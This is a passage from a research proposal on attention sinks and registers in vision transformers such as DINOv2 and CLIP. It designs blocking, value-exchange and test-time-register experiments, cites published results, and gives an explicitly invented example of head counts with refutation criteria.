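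The attention-only models are particularly useful because they lack the MLP neurons that create outliers in larger models. Finding sparse patch heads in layer 1 of a two-layer attention-only model would show that such heads can develop without those neurons. Retraining the model with full, constant and null tokens would show which of these the heads use.

A toy model can't show what happens in DINOv2 or CLIP. Outliers depend on depth and partly on model size, so their absence from a four-layer network is weak evidence about a twelve-layer one. If the four-layer network also had no sparse heads, that wouldn't count against the register explanation.

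### Blocking attention and exchanging values

The training test shows whether attention moves. Interventions on the finished models can then show whether the heads use what the registers contain.

A blocking experiment would take a model trained with registers, set the attention from patch queries to registers to zero in the first third of the layers, and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the attention then falls on the same kinds of patches that early heads favour in models without registers, those patches and the registers probably serve the same purpose.

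A drop in performance after blocking attention to the register would be harder to interpret, because removing a strong sink increases the attention on every other token. The control is to keep the attention on the register but replace its value vector with the average for that head. If performance drops only with blocking, the redistributed attention caused the drop.

Researchers should also choose the outcome measure in advance. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that blocking attention at the sinks lowered the norms by 80% in DINOv2 but raised them by 355% in CLIP. A rise in norms therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every model. Segmentation accuracy and the similarity between the original and altered patch tokens would be better measures.

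**Exchange between images.** Parodi and colleagues have already swapped whole register vectors between images after each layer, one layer at a time. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with registers. Correspondence is the accuracy of matching points between two images.

| Model and task | Unmodified | Registers zeroed | Registers exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small: classification | 67.3% | 48.4% | 67.8% |
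| Small: correspondence | 69.1% | 64.3% | 68.5% |
| Small: segmentation | 71.3% | 61.7% | 71.2% |
| Base: classification | 74.5% | 55.2% | 74.7% |
| Base: correspondence | 71.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Base: segmentation | 72.3% | 64.1% | 72.3% |

This is strong evidence against the storage account for these models and tasks. The exchange altered the patch tokens (their average cosine similarity to the originals fell to 0.952 in the small model), but task performance hardly dropped.

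Parodi and colleagues intervened throughout the network, so their result covers later layers as well as early ones. They note that interventions in single layers could still reveal dependencies that theirs missed. They also did not test the giant model, where the registers contribute much more to the last layer. A test for early layers would exchange only the registers' value vectors in early heads and keep the keys, so that the attention doesn't change in the layer under test. The replacement values should come from images of a different class, since two photographs of dogs might have interchangeable registers.

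Varma and colleagues saw a sudden drop in similarity after replacing two registers with their averages. This seems to conflict with the similarity of 0.959 that Parodi and colleagues found after replacing all four. The choice of average may explain the difference. Parodi and colleagues used a separate average for each layer, and an average from the wrong layer could be almost as unlike the model's usual activations as a vector of zeros. Running both procedures with the same code would settle this.

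**Test-time registers.** An extra token added to a finished model is a useful control because it shows what its mere presence does. If query $i$ gives this token $t$ a weight of $A'_{it}$, the other weights in layer 1 become

$$A'_{ij} = (1 - A'_{it})\,A_{ij}$$

The new token reduces the attention to every other token by the same fraction, so it can't change their relative weights. If a first-layer head gave 80% of its patch attention to one corner, it will still do so after the token is added. If the matching head in a model trained with registers gives that corner only 5% of its patch attention, the change must come from training.

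Before the first layer where researchers edit the register neurons, the only change is the extra token, which can have small indirect effects in later layers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* made no edits in the first twelve layers of DINOv2-L and found no difference in the [CLS] attention maps there. Every account of early sparse heads would predict this result.

### An example with invented counts

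Suppose a model has 12 heads in each of its first four layers, or 48 early heads. The counts below are invented. The first column of numbers shows the model trained without registers, and the others show four possible results of training it with four registers.

| Main target of the head | No registers | Disappearance | Relocation | Persistence | Registers replace [CLS] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
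| Patch | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| [CLS] | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Register | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Not sparse | 24 | 33 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Disappearance means that nine heads stop being sparse and none of them attends mainly to a register. Relocation means that nine heads attend to registers instead of patches. Persistence means that the ten patch heads remain, and matching must show that they still attend most to the same patches. If they attend most to different patches, the registers have changed the heads without becoming the main target of their attention.

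The last column is easy to mistake for relocation, because nine heads attend mainly to registers in both cases. Here, though, those nine heads previously attended to [CLS], and the ten patch heads are unaffected. A researcher who counted only register heads, or who left [CLS] out of the analysis, would wrongly infer relocation.

Counts can also exaggerate small changes. A head whose favoured patch drops from 51% of the attention to 49% leaves the sparse group although almost nothing has happened. The researchers should therefore also measure, in matched heads, how much of the lost attention went to registers:

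$$f = \frac{\text{attention gained by registers}}{\text{attention lost by the favoured patches}}$$

If a patch's share of the head's attention falls from 80% to 10% and the registers' share rises from 0 to 65%, $f$ is 0.93. If the head had spread that attention over the image instead, $f$ would be close to 0.

### Results that would refute each version

The following cutoffs are conventions, but the researchers should set them before training. They apply to models with four registers, provided the registers remove the late outliers from the patches and leave the number of offset heads roughly unchanged.

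The weak version predicts relocation, so it would pass if at least 80% of the early patch heads changed their target and $f$ was above 0.8. Persistence would refute it if at least 80% of those heads still attended to the same patches in every seed. Disappearance would also refute it if the patches lost most of their attention but $f$ stayed below 0.2, because the attention would have gone somewhere other than the registers. Intermediate results would mean that registers replace patches only in some heads, and the researchers should then report which ones.

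It would also count heavily against the strong version if the attention stayed where it was instead of moving to the registers. If the attention does move, further tests can show what the heads need from the registers. The claim that they need storage is wrong if constant tokens absorb as much attention as full registers without hurting performance, and swapping early register values between images has no effect on later layers or tasks. If null tokens work equally well, the claim that the heads need a spare token for computation is also wrong.

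The strong version would pass only if full registers worked better than constant tokens and exchanging their early values reduced performance on tasks that depend on the particular image. The exchange results from the small and base DINOv2 models make this unlikely at those sizes, so the giant model is a better place to test it.
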